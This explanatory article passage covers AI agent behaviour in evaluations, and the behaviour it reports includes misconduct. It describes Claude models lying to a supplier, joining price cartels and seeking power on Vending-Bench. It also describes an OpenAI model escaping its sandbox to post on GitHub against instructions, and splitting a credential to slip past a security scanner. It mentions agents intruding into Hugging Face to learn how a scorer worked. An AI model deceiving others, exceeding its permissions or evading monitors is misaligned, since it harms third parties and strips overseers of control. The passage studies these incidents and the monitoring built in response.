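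Earlier Claude models also differed in how they pursued the same objective. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that three predecessors had used deceptive and power-seeking tactics to maximise their balance. The company found no such tactics in Claude Opus 4.8. That model still joined price cartels, but less often, and it earned less money. In June, Claude Fable 5 partly reversed this change by lying to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote and planning to make a competitor dependent on its supplies. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that Fable 5 rationalised such behaviour more than any other model the company had tested. An instruction to maximise money therefore leaves much of an agent's behaviour open, and training seems to determine much of what the instruction does not.

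It's unclear whether any of these models would treat real customers this way. A model that recognised the shop as a simulation could have been playing a game, and a person who bankrupts a rival in a board game may still be honest at work. Days before the Arena results came out, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models in its own tests. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established whether models separate simulation from reality as reliably as people do. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the model and Andon Labs' business is testing agents.

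### Persistence against instructions

The OpenAI model with the weak memory for instructions also kept going when its operators would have preferred it to stop. OpenAI had built it to work on its own for very long periods, and it had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. When earlier models hit the limits of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often looked for a way out.

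In one test, OpenAI had a model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for slowing down learning at the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit their results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its result on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

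The model had two conflicting instructions, and it may have lost track of the one about Slack. In another incident, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the computer that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner would never find it whole. It stated in its reasoning, and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so forgetting doesn't explain this incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents seemed to have intruded into the company Hugging Face in July mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

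Training with a generous budget might produce this kind of persistence, because the model can try again after each failed attempt. OpenAI doesn't describe how the model's training episodes ended, so this is only a possible explanation. In these incidents the model was trying to finish a particular task, and they don't show that it wanted to stay switched on. A recurring reward gives an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown when the agent expects to lose reward by being shut down.

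OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring access, it built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions and to take fewer actions without permission. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would have refused. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. For an agent running a greenhouse, this would mean checking a month of vent settings together as well as approving each one.

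When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed case was a command that timed out before it could end every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. OpenAI chose the situations, built the monitor and rated the severity, and it published no counts that an outsider could check. In July, it reported no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but several weeks of limited use inside one company is a short trial for an agent that someone might leave running for ten years.
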